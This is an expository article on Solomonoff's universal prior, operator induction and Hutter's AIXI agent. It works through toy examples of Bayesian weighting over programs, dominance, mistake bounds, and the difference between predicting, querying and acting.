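# Universal priors, Solomonoff induction and AIXI as ways of learning an unknown function from questions and answers

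## Functions, questions and the program-length prior

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness. Solomonoff's version includes a *universal prior*, a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive. It gives some probability to every hypothesis that a program can express, and more to those with shorter programs.

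A learner can use such a prior to learn an unknown function f, the *target function*, from questions and their answers. The learner sees these pairs but not how f works, and assumes only that some program computes f. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) calls this problem *operator induction* and defines it very broadly. The questions could be English sentences, descriptions of mushrooms with "edible" and "poisonous" as the answers, or numbers with noisy measurements of an unknown curve as the answers. Since answers can be noisy, f may be random, in which case a program for f gives the probability of each possible answer instead of a single answer.

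Solomonoff's solution, in outline, is to keep every program that might be f, give each a weight based on its length, reduce the weight of those that fit the answers badly, and predict using the weights that remain.

### Predicting, asking and acting

A learner might be doing any of three things with f, and it's easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Errors do the least harm when the learner only predicts. Someone else picks each question, the learner gives a probability for each possible answer, and then it sees the true answer. A bad forecast is a single mistake, and the learner still receives the next question and its answer.

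Sometimes the learner can choose which question to ask. A question is then informative only if the remaining candidate functions give different answers to it. A learner can forecast well without knowing which question to ask. It can be nearly certain of every answer that comes up and still be unable to tell two quite different functions apart, because nobody has asked a question on which they differ.

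Acting in f's place is harder than either, because the learner's output now affects the world in place of f's answer. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a version of this problem in which an *imitator* tries to pick the actions that a *demonstrator*, such as a human expert, would have picked. One early mistake can change everything that happens afterwards. For example, a driving agent can learn from crashes only if it gets a new car after each one.

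Evidence is also a problem, because when the learner answers a question, f does not, and the right answer may never appear. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives the example of a list of labelled items that ends with one whose label is missing. A signal before each item shows whether the world will supply the label ("observe") or the learner must ("act"). Every recorded label followed an "observe" signal, so a rule that switches to different labels after "act" still fits the record perfectly. Predicting the earlier labels well therefore doesn't establish what to output for the last one.

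The word *query* has two uses here. Querying f means putting a question to it, while an imitator queries by asking the demonstrator to choose the next action.

### Programs, universal machines and K(f)

The theory needs a fixed definition of a program, and the usual choice is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a person calculating on paper by fixed rules. A Turing machine takes a string of bits as input and either halts with an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a *partial function*, which may have no value on some inputs. A function with a value on every input is *total*.

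Each machine's rules fit into a finite string, so we can number all the machines T1, T2, T3 and so on. A single *universal machine* U can simulate all of them. Given a number i and an input x, U reconstructs the rules of Ti and carries them out on x. An interpreter for a programming language does the same job, so we can safely think of U as a programming language.

With U fixed, the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The function "1 if x is odd" has a short program. A table of 1,000 yes-or-no answers chosen by coin flips almost never does, because there are 2^1000 such tables and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. Fewer than one table in a thousand therefore has a program that short. A learner can do little more than memorise a typical table. Giving more weight to short programs is a bet that f is one of the rare exceptions.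 K(f) depends on U, but changing the machine shifts it by at most a constant that is the same for every f. No program can compute K(f) in general.

### Weights that add up to at most 1

The program-length prior gives an n-bit program the weight 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because there are 2^n strings of n bits, so the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1. Solomonoff's early measure had this defect, as Bédard shows. Chaitin and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, fixed it in the mid-1970s.

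They required programs to mark their own end. The machine reads a program bit by bit, and those bits alone must determine where the program stops, so no valid program can be the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property, such as 0, 10, 110 and 1110, is called *prefix-free*.

The weights of a prefix-free set of programs add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. To prove it, assign to each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that program. The program 0 gets the left half of the interval, 10 gets the next quarter, 110 the next eighth, and 1110 the next sixteenth. In general, an n-bit program gets a stretch of length 2^-n. Two stretches could overlap only if one program began with the other, which the prefix-free condition rules out. Since the stretches don't overlap and all lie within an interval of length 1, their total length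 is at most 1. The weight 2^-n is also the probability that a machine reading coin flips as its program will read that particular n-bit program.

The *universal mixture* is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses that programs express. The sum is over programs rather than functions because many programs compute the same function and no algorithm can determine which ones do. The duplicates are harmless because they add to the total weight of the function they compute, and that total is always at least 2^-K(f).

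### Four functions on eight inputs

A toy case shows how the weights behave. The questions are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, the answers are 0 or 1, and the learner considers only four functions. Suppose their programs are the four strings above, with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. (Real programs for these functions would be longer.)

| Function | Rule | Answers to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Weight | Normalised weight |
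|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1/2 | 8/15 |
| B | 1 if x is odd | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1/4 | 4/15 |
| C | 1 if x is at least 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1/8 | 2/15 |
| D | 1 only at 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1/16 | 1/15 |

The raw weights add up to 15/16, and dividing each by 15/16 makes the total 1.

The learner updates by Bayes' rule. After each answer, multiply every candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the answer, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1. In the notation of Solomonoff, where O_j(A|Q) is the probability of answer A to question Q under program j, the weight of program j after n pairs is proportional to

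2^-(length of j) × O_j(A1|Q1) × O_j(A2|Q2) × … × O_j(An|Qn).

For a deterministic function, the factor for each answer is 1 if the function gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong. One wrong answer reduces a candidate's weight to zero permanently, and the remaining deterministic candidates keep the same weights relative to one another. A random candidate loses weight more gradually. For example, a fair coin gives every answer probability 1/2, so its weight halves with each answer relative to a deterministic candidate that was right.

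Now let the target be D, and let the questions arrive in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 5.

All four functions give 0 at 0 and at 2, so the learner forecasts 0 with certainty both times. Both forecasts are correct, but the weights don't change, so the learner has learned nothing about f.

Only C gives 1 on question 4, so the forecast for 0 is 8/15 + 4/15 + 1/15 = 13/15. The answer is 0, which rules out C and leaves A, B and D with weights 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. (An answer of 1 would have left only C.) Only B gives 1 on question 1, so the forecast for 0 is 8/13 + 1/13 = 9/13. The answer is again 0, which rules out B and leaves A with weight 8/9 and D with weight 1/9.

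At 5 the learner gives a probability of only 1/9 to the answer 1, which is correct. This is the learner's one mistake, and D is now the only function left.

If 5 had never come up, the learner would have made no mistakes and would have gone on giving probability 8/9 to a function that isn't f. So a learner can predict well without achieving *identification*, which means settling on a hypothesis that is right on every input.

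On the same four functions, a learner that can choose its questions should start with 5, because the answer splits the weights almost evenly: A, at 8/15, gives 0, and the other three, at 7/15 together, give 1. If the answer is 1, the learner should ask question 1 to test for B and, if B is ruled out, question 4 to decide between C and D. With the starting weights as probabilities, this plan identifies the function after 5/3 questions on average. A learner that must act in f's place is worse off. If it has seen the answers to 0, 2, 4 and 1 and must then act at 5, its more likely output is 0, which is wrong, and it may never get evidence that corrects it.

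### Dominance

Multiply together the probabilities that the learner gave to the five answers that came out:

1 × 1 × 13/15 × 9/13 × 1/9 = 1/15.

This is exactly D's starting weight. The mixture's probability for a run of answers is a sum with one term per candidate, and each term is the candidate's weight times the probability which that candidate gives to the answers. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Writing M for the mixture and w(f) for the starting weight of f,

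M(answers) ≥ w(f) × f(answers).

This property is called *dominance*. Since D gives probability 1 to its own answers, M never falls below 1/15, however long the run. M shrinks whenever the learner gives the correct answer a probability below 1, so the learner's total doubt about correct answers is limited. All the error bounds for this method build on that limit.

The proof assumed only that w(f) is above zero, so it didn't depend on program length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, emphasises this point, arguing that dominance makes the universal mixture a reliable predictor and that it isn't clear what the preference for simple hypotheses adds. The four-function example gives his view limited support, because equal weights of 1/4 would also have given dominance, and a better guarantee for D. Infinitely many programs can't all have the same positive weight, because the total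 would be infinite. In any prior over an infinite list, the weights have to approach zero as the list goes on. But the programs could be listed in an order other than length, and dominance would still hold.

### Programs that never answer

The toy example doesn't show that some programs run forever on some questions. Mixing only over total functions would avoid this problem, but no algorithm can list exactly the total computable functions. Suppose one could, and call them f1, f2, f3 and so on. Define g(x) as fx(x) + 1, one more than the value of function number x at x. Then g is total and computable, but it differs from each function fi on the list at i. Solomonoff gives this as his reason for summing over all partial functions instead.

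Temporarily adding a fifth candidate, E, shows how this affects the probabilities. E has weight 1/32, gives 0 on every question except 6, and runs forever on 6. In units of 1/32, the five weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which sum to 31. At question 6, the functions A, B and D give 0 and C gives 1. The mixture therefore gives probability 26/31 to the answer 0 and 4/31 to the answer 1, and leaves the remaining 1/31 unassigned. A probability assignment whose total can be less than 1 is called a *semimeasure*.

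One can rescale the weights to 26/30 and 4/30, and Solomonoff does the equivalent when he predicts sequences. But a learner can't know exactly how much weight is missing, because a program that is still running may halt later.

People disagree about what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two readings. The missing probability could be a real chance that the sequence ends at that point, which for an agent amounts to a chance of death. It could also be ignorance, in which case the semimeasure stands for the whole family of probability distributions that share out the missing part in every possible way. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing part tends to match an actual chance of death. Sterkenburg treats semimeasures mainly as a formal device. No computable probability distribution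 dominates all the computable ones, but some of the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, such as the universal mixture, dominate all the semimeasures of that kind.

This seems to matter little for forecasting f's answers. E is ruled out as soon as f answers question 6, because E gave no probability to either answer, and the proof of dominance doesn't require the totals to reach 1. It matters more for an agent that plans ahead, because the agent has to assign some value to futures that stop partway.

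### One prior, four uses

The programs in a universal mixture can represent different things. In operator induction, they are functions from questions to answers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) mixes over environments, which take in an agent's action and return an observation and a reward. Hutter's agent, AIXI, picks its actions to maximize total reward. Cohen and colleagues mix over policies, which are rules a demonstrator might use to choose actions. In Ortega's approach, each program generates an entire history of interaction, including the learner's own actions.

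The constructions also differ in what they count as evidence. Suppose the learner in the toy example gives A probability 8/9 and D probability 1/9, and outputs 0 when it acts in f's place at question 5. If it treated that 0 as an answer from f, Bayes' rule would eliminate D, and the learner would become certain of A because of its own guess. Ortega's rule is that a learner's own actions are never evidence. Cohen and colleagues prevent the same error by having the learner update only on actions that the demonstrator chose.

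| Construction | What it mixes over | What counts as evidence | How it picks its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's operator induction | Functions from questions to answers | Every question-answer pair revealed so far | Gives each possible answer its probability under the mixture |
| Hutter's AIXI | Environments that respond to actions | Observations and rewards, in light of the actions taken | Takes the action with the highest expected total reward |
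| The imitator of Cohen and colleagues | Policies the demonstrator might have | Only the actions that the demonstrator chose | Gives each action the lowest probability found among the leading policies, and queries the demonstrator with the probability left over |
| Ortega's imitator | Programs that generate whole interaction histories | What the world writes, never the learner's own actions | Samples an action from the mixture after updating |

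## Solomonoff's view: predicting the answers

Someone who can answer any question about a rule has learned it for most purposes, even if they can't state it. By that standard, the universal mixture solves the learning problem. It needs no assumption about where the questions come from, and its total error over an unlimited run stays below a bound that depends only on the length of a program for f. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes scoring a learner on its predictions from scoring it on which program it names. Solomonoff designed his method for the first kind of score.

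### Predicting a sequence

The theory began with sequences. A learner sees a string of bits one at a time and gives a probability for the next bit. To get these probabilities, Solomonoff imagines a universal machine that reads coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^-(length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid double counting, each p ends at the last bit that the machine reads before it has printed x.

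The learner's probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 is x followed by a 1 and x0 is x followed by a 0. Dividing by the sum, called *normalisation*, shares out the probability that is missing because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit.

Now suppose that a source μ produces the bits, using probabilities that some program can compute. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability of a 1 and the true one, and square it. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is less than

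½ ln(1/w(μ)), or roughly ½ K(μ) ln 2,

where w(μ) is the weight of μ in the mixture and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

The proof starts from dominance, the fact that M(x) is at least w(μ) × μ(x). The logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)). The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of each bit given the bits before it, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per bit. The expected value of each term is the *relative entropy* between the true probabilities and the learner's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a single bit, relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the true probability and the learner's. The expected sum of the squared differences is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ))/2.

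For a source with a 100-bit program, the limit on the total expected squared error is about 34.7. A forecast off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the learner should expect fewer than 3,470 such forecasts, however long the sequence runs. The squared errors can't stay above a fixed multiple of 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But an occasional large error can occur at any point, so Solomonoff's conclusion that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n is slightly too strong.

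No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, as Sterkenburg shows with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The mixture is therefore a standard for practical learners to approximate.

### From sequences to questions and answers

In operator induction, the learner updates the programs' weights as in the four-function example. Its forecast for the next question is the average of the programs' forecasts under the updated weights:

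P(A | Q_n+1) = w_n(1) × O_1(A | Q_n+1) + w_n(2) × O_2(A | Q_n+1) + …

where w_n(j) is the weight of program j after n pairs, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

To prove that these forecasts converge, Solomonoff writes every answer in binary and puts a space after it. The answers then form one long string of three symbols: 0, 1 and space. The questions stay outside the string, and both the target and the mixture take them as given. If a program of k bits describes the target, the mixture contains the target with a weight of about 2^-k, so dominance holds as before. The expected total of the squared differences is now less than

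k ln 2.

This total has no factor of ½ because it includes the differences for all possible symbols, while the earlier total included only the difference for a 1.

This limit is the same for ten questions as for ten million, and it doesn't depend on which questions are asked. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) makes this explicit for classification, where the questions are items to label. The items don't affect the proof, and Solomonoff's bound holds unchanged. Most statistical guarantees, by contrast, assume that later questions come from the same distribution as earlier ones.

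In Solomonoff's proof, the learner sees the first symbols of each answer before it predicts the rest, which helps it somewhat. Hutter points out in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that predicting a whole block of bits at once is a different task. He proves the convergence theorem for any finite set of symbols, so one can treat each possible answer as a single symbol.

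### Counting mistakes

For a deterministic f there is a simpler derivation, and it limits the number of wrong answers directly.

Let p_t be the probability that the learner gave to the correct answer to question t. The *log loss* on that question is -log2 p_t bits. It is 0 if the learner was certain of the correct answer, 1 if the learner gave it probability 1/2, and about 10 if the learner gave it one chance in a thousand. The product of all the p_t is the mixture's probability for the whole run of answers, and by dominance that is at least 2^-K(f). Taking logarithms gives

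total log loss = -log2 p_1 - log2 p_2 - … ≤ K(f).

In these bounds, K(f) stands for minus log2 of f's prior weight, which is at most the length of the shortest program for f.

Suppose the learner turns each forecast into an answer by choosing the most probable one. It makes a mistake only when some wrong answer was at least as probable as the correct one. In that case p_t was at most 1/2, so the log loss was at least 1 bit. Since the total log loss is at most K(f) bits, the learner makes at most K(f) mistakes.

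Alternatively, the learner can sample an answer according to its forecast. Its chance of a mistake on question t is then 1 - p_t, which is at most -ln p_t. This bound equals ln 2 times the log loss in bits, so the expected number of mistakes is at most K(f) ln 2.

These limits are *mistake bounds*, which cap the total number of wrong answers over an unlimited run. For a 100-bit function, the bound is 100 mistakes for always giving the most probable answer and about 69 expected mistakes for sampling an answer.

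Sampling's lower limit isn't a reason to prefer it, because the two limits come from different worst cases. The first learner does worst when, on a hundred questions, it gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1/2 and picks the wrong one. A learner that sampled would get about half of those questions right. Sampling does worst on a long series of questions where it is slightly unsure of the correct answer each time, and the first learner would make no mistakes on those.

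The run from the four-function example, with D as the target, shows how the log loss adds up.

| Question | Probability of the correct answer | Log loss (bits) | Most probable answer | Chance of a mistake when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 13/15 | 0.21 | Right | 0.13 |
| 1 | 9/13 | 0.53 | Right | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 3.17 | Wrong | 0.89 |
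| All five | 1/15 (product) | 3.91 | 1 mistake | 1.33 expected |

D's starting weight was 1/15, and log2 15 is 3.91, so the run used the entire allowance. With that allowance, the first method could have made at most three mistakes, and the second at most 2.7 in expectation.

The derivation assumes nothing about how the questions are chosen, so even an opponent who knows the learner's weights and picks every question can't force more than K(f) mistakes. This requires the learner to see the correct answer every time. Chernov and colleagues show that if it learns only whether it was right, as a learner that works for reward might, the number of mistakes can grow to about 2^K(f).

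### Whether another method could do better

No deterministic learner can keep its mistakes well below K(f) for every f. For any n yes-or-no questions, some table of answers makes the learner wrong every time. A program can store that table in n bits plus a small overhead, so K(f) is at most slightly larger than the number of mistakes. Chernov and colleagues give the intuition that a yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit of information about the target.

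The best argument for keeping every program, including the ones that look unlikely, is that the mixture has a far better guarantee than the simpler method of answering with the shortest program that fits the data so far. Under the simpler method, each mistake might rule out only one program, and a 100-bit program could have nearly 2^100 others ahead of it. When the mixture gives a wrong answer, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that didn't give the correct one, and all of that weight is removed.

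The argument for weighting programs by length is weaker, since dominance holds for any positive weights. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, defends the choice by comparing it with other priors. For any computable prior, K(f) is at most minus log2 of the weight it gives f, plus the length of the program that computes the prior, up to a constant. Switching to a prior with a 500-bit description could therefore lower the mistake bound for any f by at most about 500, and would raise it by much more for some functions. This defence doesn't assume that the world is simple, but it leaves a constant that depends on the universal machine, and adding 500 to the mistake bound could matter a great deal to someone who has only 200 questions.

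### Noisy answers and targets that no program computes

The log-loss argument doesn't require f to be in the mixture. Whatever produced the data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any one candidate by at most minus log2 of that candidate's weight. Sterkenburg states this bound for sequences, and the same proof works when the questions are taken as given.

Suppose that no program computes f, but a 100-bit program predicts its yes-or-no answers fairly well. For each question, the program gives one answer probability 0.9, and that answer is correct 90% of the time. Its log loss averages 0.47 bits per question, or about 4,690 bits over 10,000 questions. The mixture's total log loss is at most 100 bits higher, about 4,790 bits, which adds at most 0.01 bits per question.

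With noisy answers, even a learner that knew the true probabilities would make mistakes, so it makes sense to compare the mixture with such an *informed* learner. Hutter shows that the square root of the mixture's expected number of mistakes exceeds the square root of the informed learner's by at most √(2 K(f) ln 2), which is about 11.8 for a 100-bit target. If the informed learner expects 1,000 mistakes, the mixture expects at most about 1,880, or 88% more. If the informed learner expects 100,000, the mixture expects at most about 107,600, or less than 8% more. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also proves that the mixture makes finitely many errors whenever the informed learner does.

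### Whether to model the questions

An alternative to operator induction is to write the data as a single string, q1 a1 q2 a2 and so on, and apply the sequence predictor to it. Hutter treats classification this way, as a special case of sequence prediction. But the programs in the predictor's mixture then have to generate the questions as well as the answers, whereas those in operator induction take the questions as input and assign probabilities only to the answers.

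The error bounds differ as a result. For the single string, the convergence theorem requires a program that generates questions and answers together, and the bound depends on that program's length. Suppose f takes 100 bits and the questions are photographs of handwritten letters. A program that generates the photographs in the right order might need millions of bits, and a bound of millions of errors is useless. If the photographs come from no computable source, the theorem gives no bound. The bound for operator induction is 100 ln 2 in both cases.

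In operator induction, a new question alone never changes the weights, but in the single-string method, programs that predicted the question well gain weight, and their forecasts of the answers then count for more. This could help if the questions contain information about f, for example because a teacher picked them to illustrate the rule. Still, Solomonoff suspects that modelling the questions is usually more work than the task needs, since regularities in how answers depend on questions may be easier to find than regularities in the question-answer pairs.

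### Regular answers to irregular questions

The convergence theorem doesn't cover questions with no pattern, but the single-string method might still learn f from them. Hutter raised this problem in 2004, and it stayed open until Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane solved it for deterministic answers in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011).

Their simplest example is a string of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it. The first bit of each pair can be anything, so it acts as a question, and f is the rule "repeat the bit". A child would soon predict every second bit correctly. But the convergence theorem doesn't apply to the string if the first bits follow no computable distribution.

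Suppose a total computable function predicts some of the bits, makes infinitely many predictions, and is always right. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor's probability for the correct bit then tends to 1 on the bits that the function predicts.

The proof compares M(x), the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, with m(x), the total weight of only those that print exactly x and halt. A program that has matched the data so far but is about to print a wrong answer can be modified to run f alongside and halt at the first disagreement, so that it prints exactly the data so far plus one wrong bit. The total weight of the programs that give the wrong answer is therefore at most a constant times m of that string. Changing a string's last bit changes m by at most a constant factor, so the bound also holds, with a different constant, for m of the string with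 the correct bit. Four other mathematicians had recently shown that m(x)/M(x) tends to 0 along every infinite sequence, so the wrong answer's share of the weight also tends to 0.

The result fails without normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues construct a string of repeated bits on which the unnormalised probability of the correct answer doesn't tend to 1, because at infinitely many places, programs that never print another bit keep a substantial share of the weight. The missing probability affects prediction here, but a learner that gives the more probable bit still ends up right, since the probability of the correct bit stays above a fixed positive number while that of the wrong bit tends to 0.

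These results are more favorable to the single-string method than the convergence theorem alone, but operator induction still has the stronger guarantee. Lattimore and colleagues prove only that the errors converge to zero. They leave open whether the total error is at most a constant times K(f), and whether their result extends to random answers. Operator induction has such a bound, which also covers random answers, because it does not predict the questions.

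### From algebra to linguistics

Solomonoff raises an objection to his own bound. If we ask the learner about algebra until it makes almost no errors and then switch to linguistics, the errors will return. He replies that the bound allows for this, because k suddenly increases. A function that answers questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra.

Taken literally, the reply can't be right, because f is a fixed function and its length doesn't change when the subject does. A more careful version uses the fact that the mistake bound holds for any function that agrees with f on the questions asked so far. During the algebra questions, that could be an algebra-only function of, say, 300 bits, so the learner makes at most 300 mistakes on them. Once the linguistics questions begin, that function no longer fits. The shortest one that does might take 5,300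 bits, which would raise the limit on total mistakes to 5,300.

With this reply the theorem still holds, but it is much less useful to someone using the learner. The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, not when it makes them. K(f) is unknown, so a user who sees a thousand correct answers in a row can't tell how many mistakes are left. Hutter acknowledges that total bounds give no guarantee for the next instance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the bound as showing that the mixture can predict any computable sequence with high probability after "a relatively short initial segment", but the bound doesn't imply that the errors come early.

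Suppose the questions are 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order, and f answers 0 until some large number and 1 from then on. After n answers of 0, the mixture gives the answer 1 a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This is below 1/n for most n, though it is higher for round numbers such as 2^20, which have short programs. So when the answer finally changes, the long run of successes has made the learner nearly certain of the wrong answer. The toy learner had the same problem at question 5. The mixture may well do better when the subject changes, because programs that agree about algebra can disagree about linguistics, which would make its forecasts less confident. But the programs are not guaranteed to disagree.

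How many errors remain depends on how much the past answers reveal about the rest of f. For sequences, Chernov and colleagues prove that the expected future error is at most about

(K(μ given the data so far) + K(number of symbols so far)) × ln 2,

where the first term is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it has the data as input. In their example, the same 512-by-512 colour image appears over and over. A typical image of that size takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original limit is in the millions. After the learner has seen the image once, the limit on the remaining error falls to a small constant. Algebra and linguistics are nearly the opposite case. The algebra answers might determine almost all of the first 300 bits of f and very little of the other 5,000, so the limit on future errors would still be in the thousands. Earlier success helps with a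 new subject only to the extent that the two have some structure in common.

A guarantee about the next question requires an assumption about where the questions come from. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, draw N test questions at random from a fixed distribution and consider every function that agrees with f on all of them. With probability at least 1 - δ, each such function has an error rate on new questions from the same distribution of at most

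(ln(1/prior weight) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where the prior weight is that of the function in question. If a function with a prior weight of 2^-100 agrees with f on 10,000 random questions, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most 0.74% of new ones. The first term is again 100 ln 2, the number that limited the expected mistakes of a learner that samples its answers. But if all 10,000 questions were about algebra, the 0.74% applies only to algebra, and the function could still be wrong about every question in linguistics.

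## Hutter's view: learning in the service of reward

Solomonoff's learner makes forecasts but gains or loses nothing by them. Marcus Hutter's agent, AIXI, also keeps a universal mixture, but uses it to choose actions according to their expected reward. AIXI therefore learns an unknown function only as far as knowing it increases its reward.

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining Solomonoff's theory with sequential decision theory. Richard Bellman developed sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions one after another, in the 1950s.

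### The formula, term by term

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent outputs an action a_k, and the environment returns a *percept* e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. The last cycle is number m. AIXI's choice in cycle k is

a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(e_k) max(a_k+1) Σ(e_k+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × M(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m),

where

M(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = the sum of 2^-(length of q) over all programs q that output e_1…e_m when they read a_1…a_m.

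Here max(a) is the largest value over all actions a, argmax(a) is the action that gives it, and Σ(e) is a sum over all percepts e. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

M is the universal mixture over environments. Each program q reads actions and writes percepts, and it must write each percept before it reads the next action. A program that would have produced different percepts from those observed so far contributes nothing. The others keep their weights, like the functions that survived in the four-function example. The weights don't need rescaling, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which action is best. The programs are deterministic, but they also cover noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

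The square brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle to the last. Past rewards don't appear, since no action can change them.

The formula represents planning by alternating max and Σ. It maximises over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over percepts, which the agent does not control. It does so in the order they occur, so each action can depend on the percepts before it. For example, an agent that asks a question before acting can choose one action if it hears "yes" and another if it hears "no". If it had to fix the later action before hearing the answer, the answer would be no use in choosing that action.

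The last term is the *horizon*, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Hutter calls it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. He gives an example where letting the horizon grow without limit, to avoid this choice, goes badly wrong. An agent that works for n days in a row may then take n² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, the agent does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100. An agent with no last day can always gain by working longer first, so it never rests and gets no reward. Giving less weight to later rewards keeps the total finite, but the discount rate is then arbitrary instead.

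Hutter also gives an equivalent definition without the alternation. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Each policy would collect some total reward from each program that fits the past, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest average total, using the weights.

### What comes from Solomonoff and what is new

AIXI takes its programs, its weights and its use of Bayes' rule from Solomonoff. A version of his convergence theorem also applies to forecasts of the next percept in any computable environment. Actions in AIXI correspond to questions in operator induction, because the programs read them as input and don't have to predict them.

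AIXI adds reward and planning to Solomonoff induction. A forecaster can already make decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls such settings passive, because taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. AIXI is meant for both passive settings and active ones, such as chess, where one bad move can ruin the rest of the game.

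Sunehag and Hutter argue for maximising expected reward by treating each decision as a bet that the agent may accept or refuse. The agent must accept any bet that can't lose, any positive multiple of a bet it accepts, and any two accepted bets combined. They prove that an agent meeting these conditions acts as if it had probabilities and maximised its expected reward. Two further conditions lead to weights based on program length and to Bayes' rule. These results show that the agent's choices are consistent with one another, which is weaker than showing that it will earn much reward.

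### Three ways to turn a function into an environment

An unknown function f can become an environment in several ways, and AIXI's prospects differ greatly between them.

| Version | Who picks the question x | The agent's action | What the agent observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers revealed | The environment | A guess at f(x) | The true answer, then the next question | 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one |
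| Right or wrong only | The environment | A guess at f(x) | The next question | 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one |
| Low values | The agent | The question x | f(x) | Minus f(x) |

In the first two versions the questions arrive as observations, so AIXI's programs have to generate them. AIXI therefore loses the main advantage of operator induction. In the third version the questions are actions, and the programs only have to supply answers.

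### Guessing for a reward

Hutter starts with the simplest case, in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. With only two possible answers, the guess and the reward together reveal the true bit, so the first two versions of the problem give the agent the same information. An agent that knew the true probabilities would make the same guesses as an informed predictor, whatever its horizon, because a guess has no effect on later bits.

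AIXI is not identical to Solomonoff's predictor, although one would expect the two to match in the same way. Solomonoff's predictor has a built-in assumption that the next bit is 0 or 1 regardless of the guess, so the probabilities of the two bits must add up to 1. AIXI has no built-in assumption that its task is prediction. Its mixture includes environments that reward every guess, environments that reward none, and environments whose rewards have nothing to do with a hidden sequence. So the probabilities of a reward for guessing 0 and for guessing 1 don't have to add up to 1.

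This weakens the mistake bound. When Solomonoff's predictor gets a bit wrong, it eliminates programs with at least half the total weight, but a wrong guess by AIXI can eliminate much less. If the mixture gives a 3% chance of reward for guessing 0 and a 2% chance for guessing 1, AIXI guesses 0. When no reward comes, that eliminates the programs that predicted one, which had only 3% of the weight.

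Hutter's bound for AIXI uses the same idea. Let z be the true sequence, and let K(z) be the length of its shortest program. A few extra instructions turn that program into an environment that rewards every guess matching z. The environments that reward the correct guess therefore always have a total weight of at least 2^-(K(z)+c), where c is a constant. AIXI guesses wrong only when the environments that reward the wrong guess have at least as much weight, and the mistake rules all of them out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so AIXI makes at most 2^(K(z)+c) mistakes.

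Even ignoring c, this bound allows about a million mistakes on a sequence with a 20-bit program, while Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 20. Hutter proves the bound only for an agent that looks one step ahead. He suspects that the true number of mistakes is proportional to K(z), partly because he couldn't construct a sequence on which AIXI does worse, but he describes his arguments for this as weak.

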